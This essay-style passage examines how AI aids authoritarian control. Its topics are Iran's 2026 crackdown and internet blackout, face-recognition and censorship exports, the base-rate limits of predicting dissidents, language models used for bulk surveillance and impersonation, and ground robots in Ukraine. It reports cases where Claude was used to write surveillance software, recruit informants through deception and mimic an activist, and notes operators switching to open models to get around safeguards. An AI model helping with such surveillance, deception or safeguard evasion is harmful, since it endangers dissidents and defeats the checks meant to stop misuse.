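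In 2022 Iran's government announced that it would use face recognition to check whether women were following its dress code. By March 2025, United Nations (UN) investigators were describing Iran's surveillance of women as "far-reaching and highly intrusive" (UN News, 2025). The surveillance did not deter the next uprising. Protests began on 28 December 2025, after the currency collapsed, and spread to at least 46 cities in two weeks, according to UN News' *Fact-finding mission urges Iran to end protest violence and restore internet* (2026). Protesters wore masks, and some climbed poles to smash the cameras.

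On 8 January the government cut communications. Filterwatch, which monitors internet censorship in Iran, reconstructed the timeline from network measurements. That afternoon, the authorities withdrew almost all of Iran's addresses in the newer of the internet's two addressing systems, which inspection equipment handles less well. The main shutdown began at about 8.15 p.m., and two hours later almost no data was crossing the border. The authorities also cut mobile phones, landlines and even the domestic network that Iran had spent over a decade building to keep services running during shutdowns.

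Text messages returned a week later, followed by domestic platforms and a few approved foreign services such as Google Search. Broader access came back on 27 January, but in mid-February traffic was only 59 per cent of its earlier level. By then Iran had switched to blocking everything except what officials approved.

This approach, called whitelisting, needs less capable technology than an ordinary filter, which has to recognise forbidden traffic even when people have disguised it. A whitelist needs only a list of what to let through. But it also harms the wider economy. Filterwatch gives an estimate of five trillion tomans in losses for each day of the blackout. The blackout was also incomplete, since volunteers shared satellite internet connections with thousands of people.

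The killing was heaviest on 8 and 9 January. Security forces fired on crowds with assault rifles and machine guns, and the UN investigators had credible reports of orders for a "decisive" crackdown without restraint. In September the investigators concluded that security forces had killed people, including at least 221 children, on a massive scale in every province, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). They described many of the violations as crimes against humanity.

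Estimates of the death toll differ about tenfold. The government announced 3,117 deaths in January 2026, including members of the security forces. Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, has published a list of more than 4,200 dead after months of checking identities, according to the Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda. HRANA, a news agency run by Iranian activists in the United States, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February. Abdelilah and Métézeau cite early estimates of more than 30,000 deaths in 48 hours.

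Sara Hossain, the chair of the UN investigation, spoke only of "thousands", according to Iran International's *UN fact-finding mission urges Iran accountability for deadly crackdown*. In July, *Six Months After Iran's January 2026 Protests, Questions Over the Death Toll* (Novak, 2026) still described the total as uncertain. Lists of confirmed deaths are best read as minimums, because families may be afraid to speak and the blackout cut off witnesses. No comparable list supports the figure of 30,000, so it is much less certain.

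The shooting probably did far more than the technology to clear the streets. Iran had owned FindFace for five years, and people had still come out to protest. The government had also ended an uprising in November 2019, before the first of these FindFace licences. It cut off the internet for about a week and killed more than 300 people by Amnesty International's count, or about 1,500 according to Reuters. Both times, it relied on cutting communications and on security forces who were willing to shoot. The later blackout presumably made it harder for protesters to regroup and for the world to see the killing, but nobody can measure its separate effect because it began on the same evening as the worst violence.

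Technology may have mattered more afterwards. The security forces detained tens of thousands of people, and by September the authorities had executed at least 29 men in connection with the protests. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian cybersecurity researcher, told Abdelilah and Métézeau that police can save video, identify people in it later and arrest them once the streets are calm. Fatemi assumes that Iran used FindFace this way in January, but nobody has been able to verify it.

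The police also had simpler ways to find people. They arrested wounded protesters at hospitals. A man named Mansur said that after the 2022 protests, the police used a bank's security camera footage of him handing out leaflets to trace his 13-year-old daughter to her school. Face recognition probably led to more arrests, but the available evidence does not show how many more.

Xu expected surveillance to let rulers act early and avoid this kind of violence. Iran had the surveillance, but the currency collapse brought out more people than the police could arrest in advance. So a government can run its domestic surveillance on old imported software and still depend on its soldiers in a crisis. Imported technology also has risks, since Israel reportedly hacked Tehran's traffic cameras before the war that began in February.

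### Buying the tools

Iran's purchases were not unusual. NtechLab has advertised 400 major customers in 34 countries, and its website does not list Iran among them. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), Ecuador has a national network of Chinese-made cameras, and police and domestic intelligence officers watch the footage from control rooms.

Repression in one country can help create products for others. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese companies produced about 49 per cent more software in the two years after winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, and were about three times as likely to start exporting. Much of the extra software was for commercial customers, so police contracts did not limit the companies to a narrow market.

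*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese face-recognition AI, especially in years of domestic unrest. The pattern did not appear in AI imports from the United States or in China's exports of other advanced technologies. Imports of Chinese face-recognition AI also coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions, although a government that is already becoming more repressive would probably buy such tools anyway.

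Countries can import censorship equipment as well. In September 2025, journalists and human rights groups published findings based on more than 100,000 documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company linked to Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall. Geedge sells equipment that internet providers install in their data centres, where it can inspect traffic, block websites and trace individual users. Its customers included Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Myanmar and Pakistan, none of which is close to the frontier of AI. According to the documents, the system in Myanmar could monitor 81 million connections at once.

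Pakistan's case shows how hard it is to cut off supply. Its earlier filtering system came from Sandvine, a Canadian company. After Sandvine withdrew, Pakistan turned to Geedge, which reused some of the equipment Sandvine left behind. The European Union sanctioned NtechLab in 2023 and the United States blacklisted it in 2024, but by then Iran had held licences from the company with no expiry date for several years.

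*The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (October 2026), from the London charity Privacy International, covers tools with equally wide markets, including face recognition, software that copies the contents of seized phones, and spyware, which secretly reads what is on a phone. The spyware cases come from Egypt, El Salvador, Mexico and Sudan, but also from Poland, Greece and the United States, so the buyers are not only dictatorships.

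Some of these tools go out of date faster than others. A copy of FindFace from 2021 can still identify most of the people it could identify then, but internet filters become less effective as developers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide what a user is doing online, find new ways to disguise traffic. A government that wants to block VPNs without shutting down the internet needs regular updates, and if it cannot write its own, it depends on a supplier such as Geedge. Its filters have to keep up with VPN developers, but they don't have to be better than other governments' filters.

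## What better AI adds to repression

Mature surveillance tools help the police most when they already have a photo, a phone number or a name. A ruler who fears an uprising would also like to identify potential organisers before they act. If that takes better AI, domestic control has more than one threshold of AI capability, and rulers with old technology have reached only the lowest.

### Known suspects and unknown opponents

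To find a known person, police match them against records that contain a right answer, which an officer can check. To find unknown opponents, police have to predict who they are, with no photo to match. They may not agree on who counts as an opponent, which could mean a member of a banned group or anyone who would join a crowd if the price of bread doubled.

Police can sometimes act early with little prediction, using only a list of past protesters. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies*, many Moscow residents who had joined earlier protests reported that police arrested them before large holidays, when no one had yet planned a demonstration. But such a list leaves out newcomers, who probably make up most of the crowd in a national uprising.

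Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI will not solve the prediction problem. They accept that it helps police identify people already on file, filter posts with predictable wording and sort leads. But police who use it to pick out risky people from a whole population face what the paper calls the autocrat's calibration dilemma. The system gives everyone a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the police act. Lowering that cut-off catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, whose families may turn against the government, while raising it to spare the innocent means missing more opponents.

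Their main example is China's health code during the Covid-19 pandemic. A green, yellow or red code on a person's phone determined whether they could travel or enter public places. The system sent some people into quarantine by mistake, and in 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian see a cycle in which the government tightened control until people rebelled, then loosened it abruptly. This is weak evidence about prediction, because the health code wasn't designed to find opponents and the lockdowns would have angered people however accurate the codes were.

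### Ten opponents in a million

When organisers are rare, even an accurate system mostly flags people who are not organisers. Suppose a city of one million people contains ten who are organising against the government, and a system classifies both organisers and everyone else correctly 99 per cent of the time. It flags nine or ten of the organisers, but also 1 per cent of the other 999,990 people, which is about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is an organiser.

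Better AI might lower the error rate, which is part of the arithmetic that Anastasopoulos and Lian write "no amount of processing power can change". The table keeps the share of organisers caught at 99 per cent and changes only the share of innocent people flagged.

| Innocent people flagged | Organisers caught | False alarms | Share of flagged people who are organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
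| 0.01% | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |

How much these differences matter depends on how many alarms the police can check. If an officer needs half an hour to dismiss a false alarm, 10,000 of them take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three officers. A police force could manage that once a year, but running the system every week would take about 150 officers for the false alarms alone. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, one or two officers could handle the weekly list, and cutting the rate by another factor of ten would save very little work. Prediction therefore has a threshold too, which depends on the size of the police force and how thoroughly it investigates.

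Nobody has published evidence that any system can predict dissent with so few false alarms. There may also be a limit to how well any AI can do this, because someone who will join a protest next spring may not know it yet, and the data may not show it. People who are already organising do leave traces, such as messages, meetings and payments, and a better system might find them. The pessimism of Anastasopoulos and Lian is therefore more convincing about future opponents than about active ones. They are right that any system that makes mistakes leaves the ruler with a trade-off, but a ruler can tolerate ten false alarms much more easily than 10,000.

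Accurate prediction becomes easier as opposition grows, but it also becomes less useful to a ruler. If 100,000 of the million residents were opponents, the original system would flag 99,000 of them and only 9,000 others, so 92 per cent of the people it flagged would be opponents. But the police could not arrest 99,000 people.

Checking each alarm again using different information can reduce false alarms. If the second check also wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent people, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, 10,000 false alarms become 100. In practice the mistakes would overlap, so the gain would be smaller. Anastasopoulos and Lian regard checking as a bottleneck because people have to do it. Large language models, which can read and write text and follow written instructions, could do some of it.

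In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested a procedure for identifying people who write online under invented names. A language model picked out details that hinted at the writer's identity, a search found candidates with similar details, and the model then compared the most likely candidates to rule out false matches. In a separate test with full internet access, their system identified users of the technology forum Hacker News with high precision, work that would take a human investigator hours.

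The police know that an anonymous critic exists but not who the critic is. A tool like this turns the search for that critic into a matching problem, which AI is good at. It does not help the police find people who have never written anything critical.

### Evasion, distorted data and fear

An accurate system may not stay accurate, because people change their behaviour once they know what the police are looking for, and older data then become a poor guide to current opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian give examples such as wearing masks, writing in code and leaving phones at home. In Hong Kong, protesters shone laser pointers at cameras.

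Better AI can recover some of this lost accuracy, for example by working out new slang from its context, but it cannot read a conversation that no device recorded. Evasion also hinders the opposition, because a group that gives up phones recruits more slowly and takes longer to warn its members. Hiding can attract attention, too. A surveillance platform that a consultant built for Mali's state intelligence service flags people who use encryption or VPNs, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that the company found and shut out of its services.

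Officials can distort the data as well. If the central government rewards stability, local officials may hide unrest, and if it rewards vigilance, they may exaggerate threats. A ministry could bypass them by using a language model to read people's posts directly, but the model's instructions can introduce new distortions. One Chinese operation, probably a contractor working for the government, had Claude rewrite critical foreign news for official briefings and put quotation marks around terms such as "human rights violations". Such briefings would mostly repeat the government's own opinions to its readers.

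Surveillance can also work without catching anyone, if people censor themselves because they think somebody may be watching. For this, a ruler needs only a reputation for having good AI, and advertising AI costs less than developing it. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that inmates could never tell whether a guard was looking at them.

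Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the bluff is fragile. Fear makes people pretend to be loyal, so the ruler learns less about how unhappy they are, and the fear fades once people see the system fail. Iranian women went on defying the dress code despite the cameras. Anastasopoulos and Lian don't measure self-censorship, but their argument fits Chen and Zhan's finding that the effect of monitoring on behaviour in China wears off. Better AI could make the fear last longer, because people would know of more neighbours whom the police had caught over a private joke.

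### Rulers who accept false arrests

The calibration dilemma assumes that the ruler wants to avoid arresting innocent people. In Xinjiang, the western Chinese region where most of the country's Uyghurs live, the authorities seem to have cared little about this. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform collected data from cameras, phones, and medical and utility records, but *From Democracies to Autocracies* reports that they used simple rules rather than machine-learning predictions to decide whom to detain. Officials could enter religious practices, such as donating to a mosque, into the platform. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, adds that early versions wrongly classed some people as high-risk, and that police had orders to follow the system anyway.

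The Israeli military's Lavender system, which recommended targets in Gaza, shows the same tolerance in war. Journalists reported that it misidentified about 10 per cent of the people it marked as targets, and that analysts spent only 20 seconds on each one, checking that the person was a man. The military says that its analysts verify targets against international law.

Indifference to mistakes therefore greatly lowers the threshold. But the Chinese government could be indifferent more easily in Xinjiang than it could elsewhere. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, less than 1 per cent of its population, so most Chinese people had no reason to fear that they would be next. A ruler who treated the majority this way would be detaining the relatives of soldiers and workers. People would also have less reason to obey, since obedience would not keep them safe. Rulers who still depend on most people's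 cooperation have more use for accuracy.

### Reading messages in bulk

For a long time, governments could collect far more messages than they could read. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the US National Security Agency's data collection in 2013, the agency struggled to show Congress what it had achieved. Its main success was catching a single $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group, according to Ball (2026) in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*. Ball, who reported on Snowden's documents, argues that AI has removed the limit on how much governments can read.

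AI now costs little enough that a government could plausibly use it to read millions of people's messages every day. Roodman and Bye found a cost of 0.04 cents for a science question. If reading one person's messages for a day cost the same, reading those of 25 million people every day would cost about $3.7 million a year. The true figure might be several times higher, and the government would still have to get the messages from phone companies and app owners or by breaking into phones.

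Governments have used language models mainly to do familiar work with fewer people. A Chinese operation that collects intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts. Anthropic found that it had shrunk to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. Its reports on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and Falun Gong figures had a section for personal weaknesses that officials could exploit. In another case, a Chinese police unit connected Claude to a government surveillance database and had it write daily reports on sensitive incidents. The consultant in Mali used Claude to write the software for a platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards and can produce a file on any phone number. The consultant also removed the step that asked officers for a warrant.

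Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI was making surveillance cheaper rather than changing whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Most of the targets were people the governments already disliked. An Iranian unit, for example, analysed 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The sorting is impressive, but people who criticise a government on Twitter are not hiding their opposition. Language models also can't reveal secrets that nobody has given them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who asked ChatGPT to name the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include their names.

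Democracies use these tools too. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that British intelligence agencies probably use AI to map relationships and identify targets. Because the agencies work in secret, the report infers much of this from leaks and purchasing documents.

### Censoring indirect speech

In November 2022, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to search for. Satire and coded slang are also hard to catch by searching for keywords. Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of the online censorship in China, but that companies still employ people to judge what it cannot. Baidu, a Chinese search company, sells a system in which its Ernie models sort posts by risk and human reviewers handle satire, coded speech and anything that depends on context.

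Ryan and colleagues also studied about 100 job advertisements from 2025 for censors. Most offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (roughly $420 to $840), less than the average wage in big cities. Employers wanted people with "political acumen" and often expected them to report the software's mistakes so that engineers could improve it.

Ryan and colleagues forecast that better AI will reduce the need for these reviewers. That seems likely for jokes and slang, which language models already handle far better than keyword filters do. But censorship also depends on what the Communist Party considers sensitive this week, and someone would have to update even a very capable model with decisions that officials made yesterday.

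### Infiltrating groups with artificial people

Secret police have always had trouble finding enough informers who can pass as members of a group. A language model can hold many conversations at once, in any dialect it knows. In one of Anthropic's cases, an operator aligned with the Chinese government, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Over several days, Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies and acted as an expert checking whether the deception was convincing. In another case, a commercial surveillance company had prepared more than 255 fake accounts posing as supporters and opponents of Iran's government, but Anthropic found them at the pilot stage.

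Opponents of a government can also use AI to impersonate people, and one opposition network carried out the most complete impersonation. People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled group, gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and had it copy his style in live conversations with his contacts. The network then analysed nearly 52,000 messages and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

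Larger operations have had mixed results. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes reports by a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who claimed that 300 people in one province were working to influence opinion and harass critics online, with similar teams supposedly working elsewhere. The user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. Some targeted dissidents reportedly posted less or gave up, but others were still active.

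Ball imagines a future in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that build up posting histories for months, join protesters' private chat groups, and pass on names and meeting places before anyone reaches the street. Nobody has documented a government doing this on that scale. Fear of such personas might still damage a movement if its members stopped trusting anyone they had not met in person. That would slow recruitment but also make infiltration harder.

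### Which models the work needed

The documented cases did not need the strongest AI in existence:

| Task | Documented user | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting posts, choosing targets and writing files | Chinese and Iranian security bodies | Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus |
| Summarising phone records | Mali's state intelligence service | Unnamed models on its own computers |
| Censoring posts in Chinese | Chinese internet companies | Baidu's Ernie and similar models, with human reviewers |
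| Posing as another person | Iranian opposition network | Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus |
| Monitoring and profiling critics | Chinese police | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, by the user's own account |

The operations used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which are less capable than Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic did not say which of the three each operation used. Axios took the use of these weaker models as evidence that governments could expand surveillance without the company's most powerful AI. The inference is fair, but for most of the period Opus was the best Claude model the operators could buy. The surveillance cases date from January to July 2026, and Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale only in June.

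The open-weight cases are stronger evidence, since DeepSeek-R1 is almost two years old. Anthropic banned the consultant in Mali, but the platform kept running because it did not depend on Claude. Klein told Axios that other users had also moved to open models when Anthropic's safeguards got in their way. A government can therefore read messages in bulk and write files on its citizens with models well behind the frontier, though better ones would presumably make fewer mistakes.

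Languages with few speakers are an exception. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models handled Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly, because companies had little to gain from serving so few speakers. The Chinese government is paying for models in these languages, and a state laboratory in Beijing is using them to develop systems that monitor opinion. A poorer government whose people speak a neglected language might have to wait until someone else's model can handle it.

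## Replacing soldiers and police

A ruler with a list of suspects still needs people to arrest them, and to confront anyone who protests in the streets. The soldiers, police and security officials who carry out a ruler's coercive orders are the ruler's enforcers. Language models already do part of an analyst's job, which is mostly reading and writing. Enforcers are probably the hardest people for a ruler to do without, because their job is physical and a ruler who lacks willing enforcers for a single day can lose power.

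### When troops refuse to fire

*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) examines 40 uprisings between 1946 and 2014 in which a mostly peaceful movement wanted to remove an authoritarian ruler, the police could not contain it, and the ruler needed the army. The outcome depended heavily on what the army did.

| The army's response | Uprisings | Ruler gone within a year |
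|---|---|---|
| Large-scale violence against protesters | 19 | 12 |
| Refusal to use it, or open support for protesters | 15 | 13 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 |

Rulers stayed in power through the year in 7 of the 19 cases where the army attacked the protesters, but in only 2 of the 21 where it did not. Some of that difference probably arises because generals are quicker to abandon a ruler who already seems likely to lose power.

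The table also shows that loyal troops did not save most rulers. Those who fell after a crackdown usually lost the support of their own allies. In Poland in 1970 the army and police shot striking shipyard workers, and colleagues in the Politburo then removed the party leader, Władysław Gomułka. A machine that always fired when ordered would not have helped him keep the Politburo's support. Peaceful mass protest also brings down fairly few dictators. Croissant and colleagues cite a dataset in which it removed 7 per cent of the autocrats who lost power between 1950 and 2012, while coups removed a third, although protest has become more important since the 1980s.

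Soldiers often refuse orders quietly. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, count soldiers who stand by as defectors, and find that defection makes a peaceful campaign much more likely to succeed. For years, the evidence on what causes defection was mixed. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, argue that earlier studies lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. When they separated these kinds, they found that peaceful campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides were more common in violent conflicts.

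Bangladesh went through most of this in five weeks in 2024, after students began protesting against quotas for government jobs. OHCHR (2025), the UN human rights office, estimates that as many as 1,400 people died, most of them shot by security forces. Shootings by police and paramilitaries did not stop the protests, so on 20 July the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, imposed a curfew and sent in the army. Some soldiers fired, but on 3 August junior officers told the army chief, General Waker-Uz-Zaman, that they did not want to shoot protesters, according to witnesses cited by OHCHR.

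At least 91 people died in clashes the next day. *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024) reports that Zaman and his generals decided that evening that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. Hasina fled to India the following day as crowds marched on her residence. Many people had been willing to shoot for her, and Zaman was her relative by marriage, but she had no force large enough to hold the capital once the army stood aside.

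In Madagascar in October 2025, an army unit called CAPSAT announced it would refuse orders to shoot at young people protesting electricity and water cuts. President Andry Rajoelina left the country within days, and the unit's colonel took power.

Soldiers also restrain a government even if it never gives them an order they would refuse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or let others do so.

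Rulers can make refusal less likely without AI, for example by dividing the security forces into specialised units so that riot police, rather than conscripts, deal with crowds. Peace Science Digest summarises a study which estimated that moderate specialisation, in an average country, cuts the likelihood of defection during an uprising from 76 per cent to 14 per cent. Robots should therefore be compared with professional riot police, who are much more reliable than frightened conscripts.

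### What each task asks of a machine

Autonomy is how much a machine does without a person steering it. A remote-controlled robot has almost none, so it still needs an operator, who can refuse orders. Remote control may still help a ruler, because distant operators can't mix with demonstrators as soldiers did in Tunisia in 2011, when they climbed out of their armoured vehicles to take pictures with them. If there are few enough operators, a ruler can also choose them more carefully than the soldiers of a whole army.

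**Guarding a building** needs the least autonomy. The place is fixed, the machine can run on mains power, and most of the work is checking who may come in, which cameras and locks already do. One person can watch many doors and step in only when an alarm goes off.

**Dispersing a crowd** takes many weapons in one place for a few hours. Dropping tear gas from a drone takes little judgement, and so does firing a remote-controlled machine gun if the ruler does not care how many people it kills. If the ruler wants to avoid a massacre, the machine or its operator has to pick out the person throwing petrol bombs, leave people a way out and stop when they run.

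Arresting a person is much harder than killing him. An arrest requires finding the right flat, climbing the stairs, getting through the door, telling the suspect from his brother, and holding a struggling man without killing him, while an explosive drone only has to reach its target. But a government that kills people it used to arrest can't question them about their friends, and it gives their families a reason to fight.

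**Holding a city** combines all these tasks, every day, among residents who have time to learn how the machines work. A 2006 US Army manual gave a rule of thumb for fighting an insurgency of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants, or 20,000 for a city of a million. If every machine needed its own operator, the ruler would still have to find most of those people, so autonomy matters more here than in guarding a palace.

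**Fighting an army** has no fixed level of difficulty, because the enemy jams the radio links, shoots at the machines and builds better ones.

### What ground robots do in Ukraine

Ukraine has a stronger reason than almost any other country to replace soldiers with machines, because it is short of soldiers and fighting a larger enemy. Its ground robots completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January, according to Defence Ministry figures reported in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026).

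Most of these robots carry ammunition and water to the front and bring the wounded back, because flying drones have made the area behind the front too dangerous for trucks to cross. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that combat makes up only 2 per cent of ground-robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the heaviest users.

In exceptional cases, robots have taken over combat tasks from soldiers. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* describes a single robot with a machine gun that reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025. People had to reload and service it every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all. In July 2026 an unmanned boat carried an armed robot to Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot rolled ashore and opened fire.

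A larger attack seems to have failed. Russian sources said that Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines near Lyman in November 2026. Two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried anti-tank weapons and eight carried explosives to detonate on arrival, according to Defense Express's *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) concluded that Russian drones had won this time, but that Ukraine was building so many robots that the next attack might get through.

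Ground robot losses are generally heavy. One brigade reported losing two to five a day in late 2025. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, although its General Staff's count since 2022 is only 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026).

*Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the US research organisation RAND, explains why robots will not soon replace infantry. Robots on wheels or tracks cannot climb, jump or wade as soldiers can. Most of the robots also depend on a link to an operator, which jamming, bad weather or a hill can interrupt. A fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed, but it limits the robot's range and an explosion can cut it.

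A robot that steered itself would not need a link to an operator, but few robots can do this. Bidochko quotes an estimate by the head of a robotics company that at most 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Software can help an operator spot enemy soldiers, but driving over shell craters without help is still so difficult that one Ukrainian company's robots drive themselves only for short stretches where the signal drops out.

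Police robots would face only some of these problems, since city streets are paved and protesters seldom have military jammers. But threats would be harder to identify in a city, where a robot meets children, shopkeepers and off-duty police, than at the front, where it can often treat anyone approaching as an enemy. Even in Ukraine, officials want people to make the decision to kill because civilians still live near the fighting, according to Small Wars Journal.

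Police forces use drones mainly as flying cameras, and officers still make the arrests. Some forces have also used remote-controlled machines for violence. In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a robot, and in 2018 Israeli forces used drones to drop tear gas on crowds at the Gaza border.

### The people behind each machine

How many machines one person can run depends on how much of the time each needs attention. If a machine needs a person for a tenth of its working time, one person could in theory run ten.

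Ukraine's heavy bomber drones come closest to replacing soldiers. They may fly for 25 minutes or more to a target, drop their bombs and fly back. A unit called Lasar's Group has software that flies the route, so one pilot can run up to five bombers and connects for only a few minutes to line up each strike, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. Small attack drones generally need a pilot each. Ground robots take even more work, because they need constant attention and their operators also have to stay in touch with the people flying drones overhead, as Defense One (2026) reports. Supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres, so one trip can take hours. RAND concludes that these robots save lives without greatly reducing the number of people an army needs.

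Robots also need mechanics. Ukrainian brigades have workshops of ten to twelve people in their drone battalions to repair and modify machines, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before, and plans for 2026 exceeded 50,000. Replacing most front-line positions would take far more, roughly 150,000 to 200,000 a year, Yuliia Trybushna of the Ukrainian company NUMO Robotics told Asia Times.

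The machines are cheap by military standards. A piloted attack drone that can fly at night and lock onto a target costs about $700. A developer estimated that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. A Ukrainian mine-clearing robot costs about $20,000.

A humanoid robot could in principle also make arrests, because it could use the same stairs, doors and vehicles as a police officer. Forethought cites a rough 2025 estimate by Todd that such a robot costs about $18 an hour, including purchase and running costs, and that mass production could bring this below $1.

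At $18 an hour, a robot that replaced one full-time officer, working 2,080 hours a year, would cost about $37,000 a year, several times a police officer's pay in a poor country. Replacing 20,000 officers would cost about $750 million a year. At $1 an hour, it would cost about $42 million, which almost any government could afford. A robot could work longer shifts than an officer, but repairs and losses would add to the cost. Both prices are for a machine that cannot yet do the job, and Forethought says that matching humans at all physical tasks needs significant technical progress.

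So far, a ruler who bought robots would mostly be replacing soldiers with operators and mechanics. This may still be worthwhile if the operators are more loyal, but it reduces the number of people the ruler depends on by far less than one might expect.

### Rifles and the vote

Some people think democracy would lose one of its foundations if machines replaced most enforcers. The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* makes this argument. In the Middle Ages the strongest soldier was an armoured horseman, who needed expensive equipment and years of training, so a small elite could hold down a large population. Guns allowed large numbers of ordinary men to defeat that elite. Governments then needed millions of people to fight for them, and a government that asks so much of people has to give them something back.

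The British case supports the argument. Before 1918, about two-fifths of British men could not vote, including many fighting in the trenches. Parliament gave nearly all men the vote before the First World War ended.

The essay suggests that this could now reverse. A state may be able to produce smart weapons without popular support, its robots may carry out orders that soldiers would refuse, and finding dissenters may take few resources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes a similar prediction about dictators with loyal drones and robots.

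The history doesn't fit the argument neatly. One reader of the essay objected that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of knights by about 1500, centuries before mass democracy. Dictators have also used mass armies effectively. The Soviet Union put tens of millions of people into uniform during the Second World War and remained a dictatorship.

Other readers proposed that the deciding factor is whether fighters are hard to replace. Athens relied on heavy infantry from its citizen class and on skilled rowers for its warships, and men with those skills could bargain. On this view, drones could help democracy if wars depend on large numbers of skilled young pilots, and harm it if wars depend on an AI model that a single company or government owns.

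On occupation, one reader argued that no number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless their owner was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby, so rulers would always need some consent. The reply was that a ruler whose robots also worked the mine would need the people around it much less. The two sides mostly agree on the mechanism but disagree about how far a ruler would go. Iran's government killed thousands of its citizens in January 2026, so some rulers are willing to kill many people, but Iran still needs its people to run the economy.

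The essay also mentions other explanations for democracy, such as that people will pay higher taxes to a government they regard as their own, and that elections can settle disputes that might otherwise become civil wars. Both explanations would still apply if robots replaced soldiers.

A narrower claim holds up best. Rulers who depend on many armed people cannot order whatever they like, as Hasina discovered, and that limit would weaken if machines could do the work of soldiers and police. This is true whether or not muskets first gave ordinary people the vote.

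### Drones and software in opponents' hands

A ruler with robots gains a lasting advantage only if the population does not keep pace, and drones are easier to get than tanks. A group of friends can afford a $700 drone. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that building and operating a swarm currently costs much less than defending against one. Rulers face this problem too, because their palaces, police stations and robot charging depots don't move.

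After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, resistance groups began dropping bombs from commercial drones, and in late 2023 the drones helped them overrun a large number of army posts. The junta then used its money to catch up, buying more drones and jamming equipment, mostly from abroad, and won back some of the towns it had lost. Either side would have fallen behind if it had stopped upgrading.

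Drones are far less useful to a peaceful movement, and using them can hurt it. The research on defection suggests that soldiers are most likely to stand aside when the crowd is unarmed. An opposition that attacks them with explosives may lose that advantage, and violent uprisings last about two and a half times as long as peaceful ones on average, according to Gates and colleagues. If a ruler had already replaced the soldiers, however, an unarmed crowd would have nobody to win over, and the opposition would lose less by turning violent.

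Opponents can use AI models as well. A Ukrainian developer estimates that radio-controlled drones become two to four times as effective with software that locks them onto their targets in the last seconds of flight. The software also makes jamming less useful, because the drone no longer needs its pilot at that point. Once such software leaks, people can copy it for free. Opponents could also use open-weight models, which can already write working attacks on software, to break into the robots.

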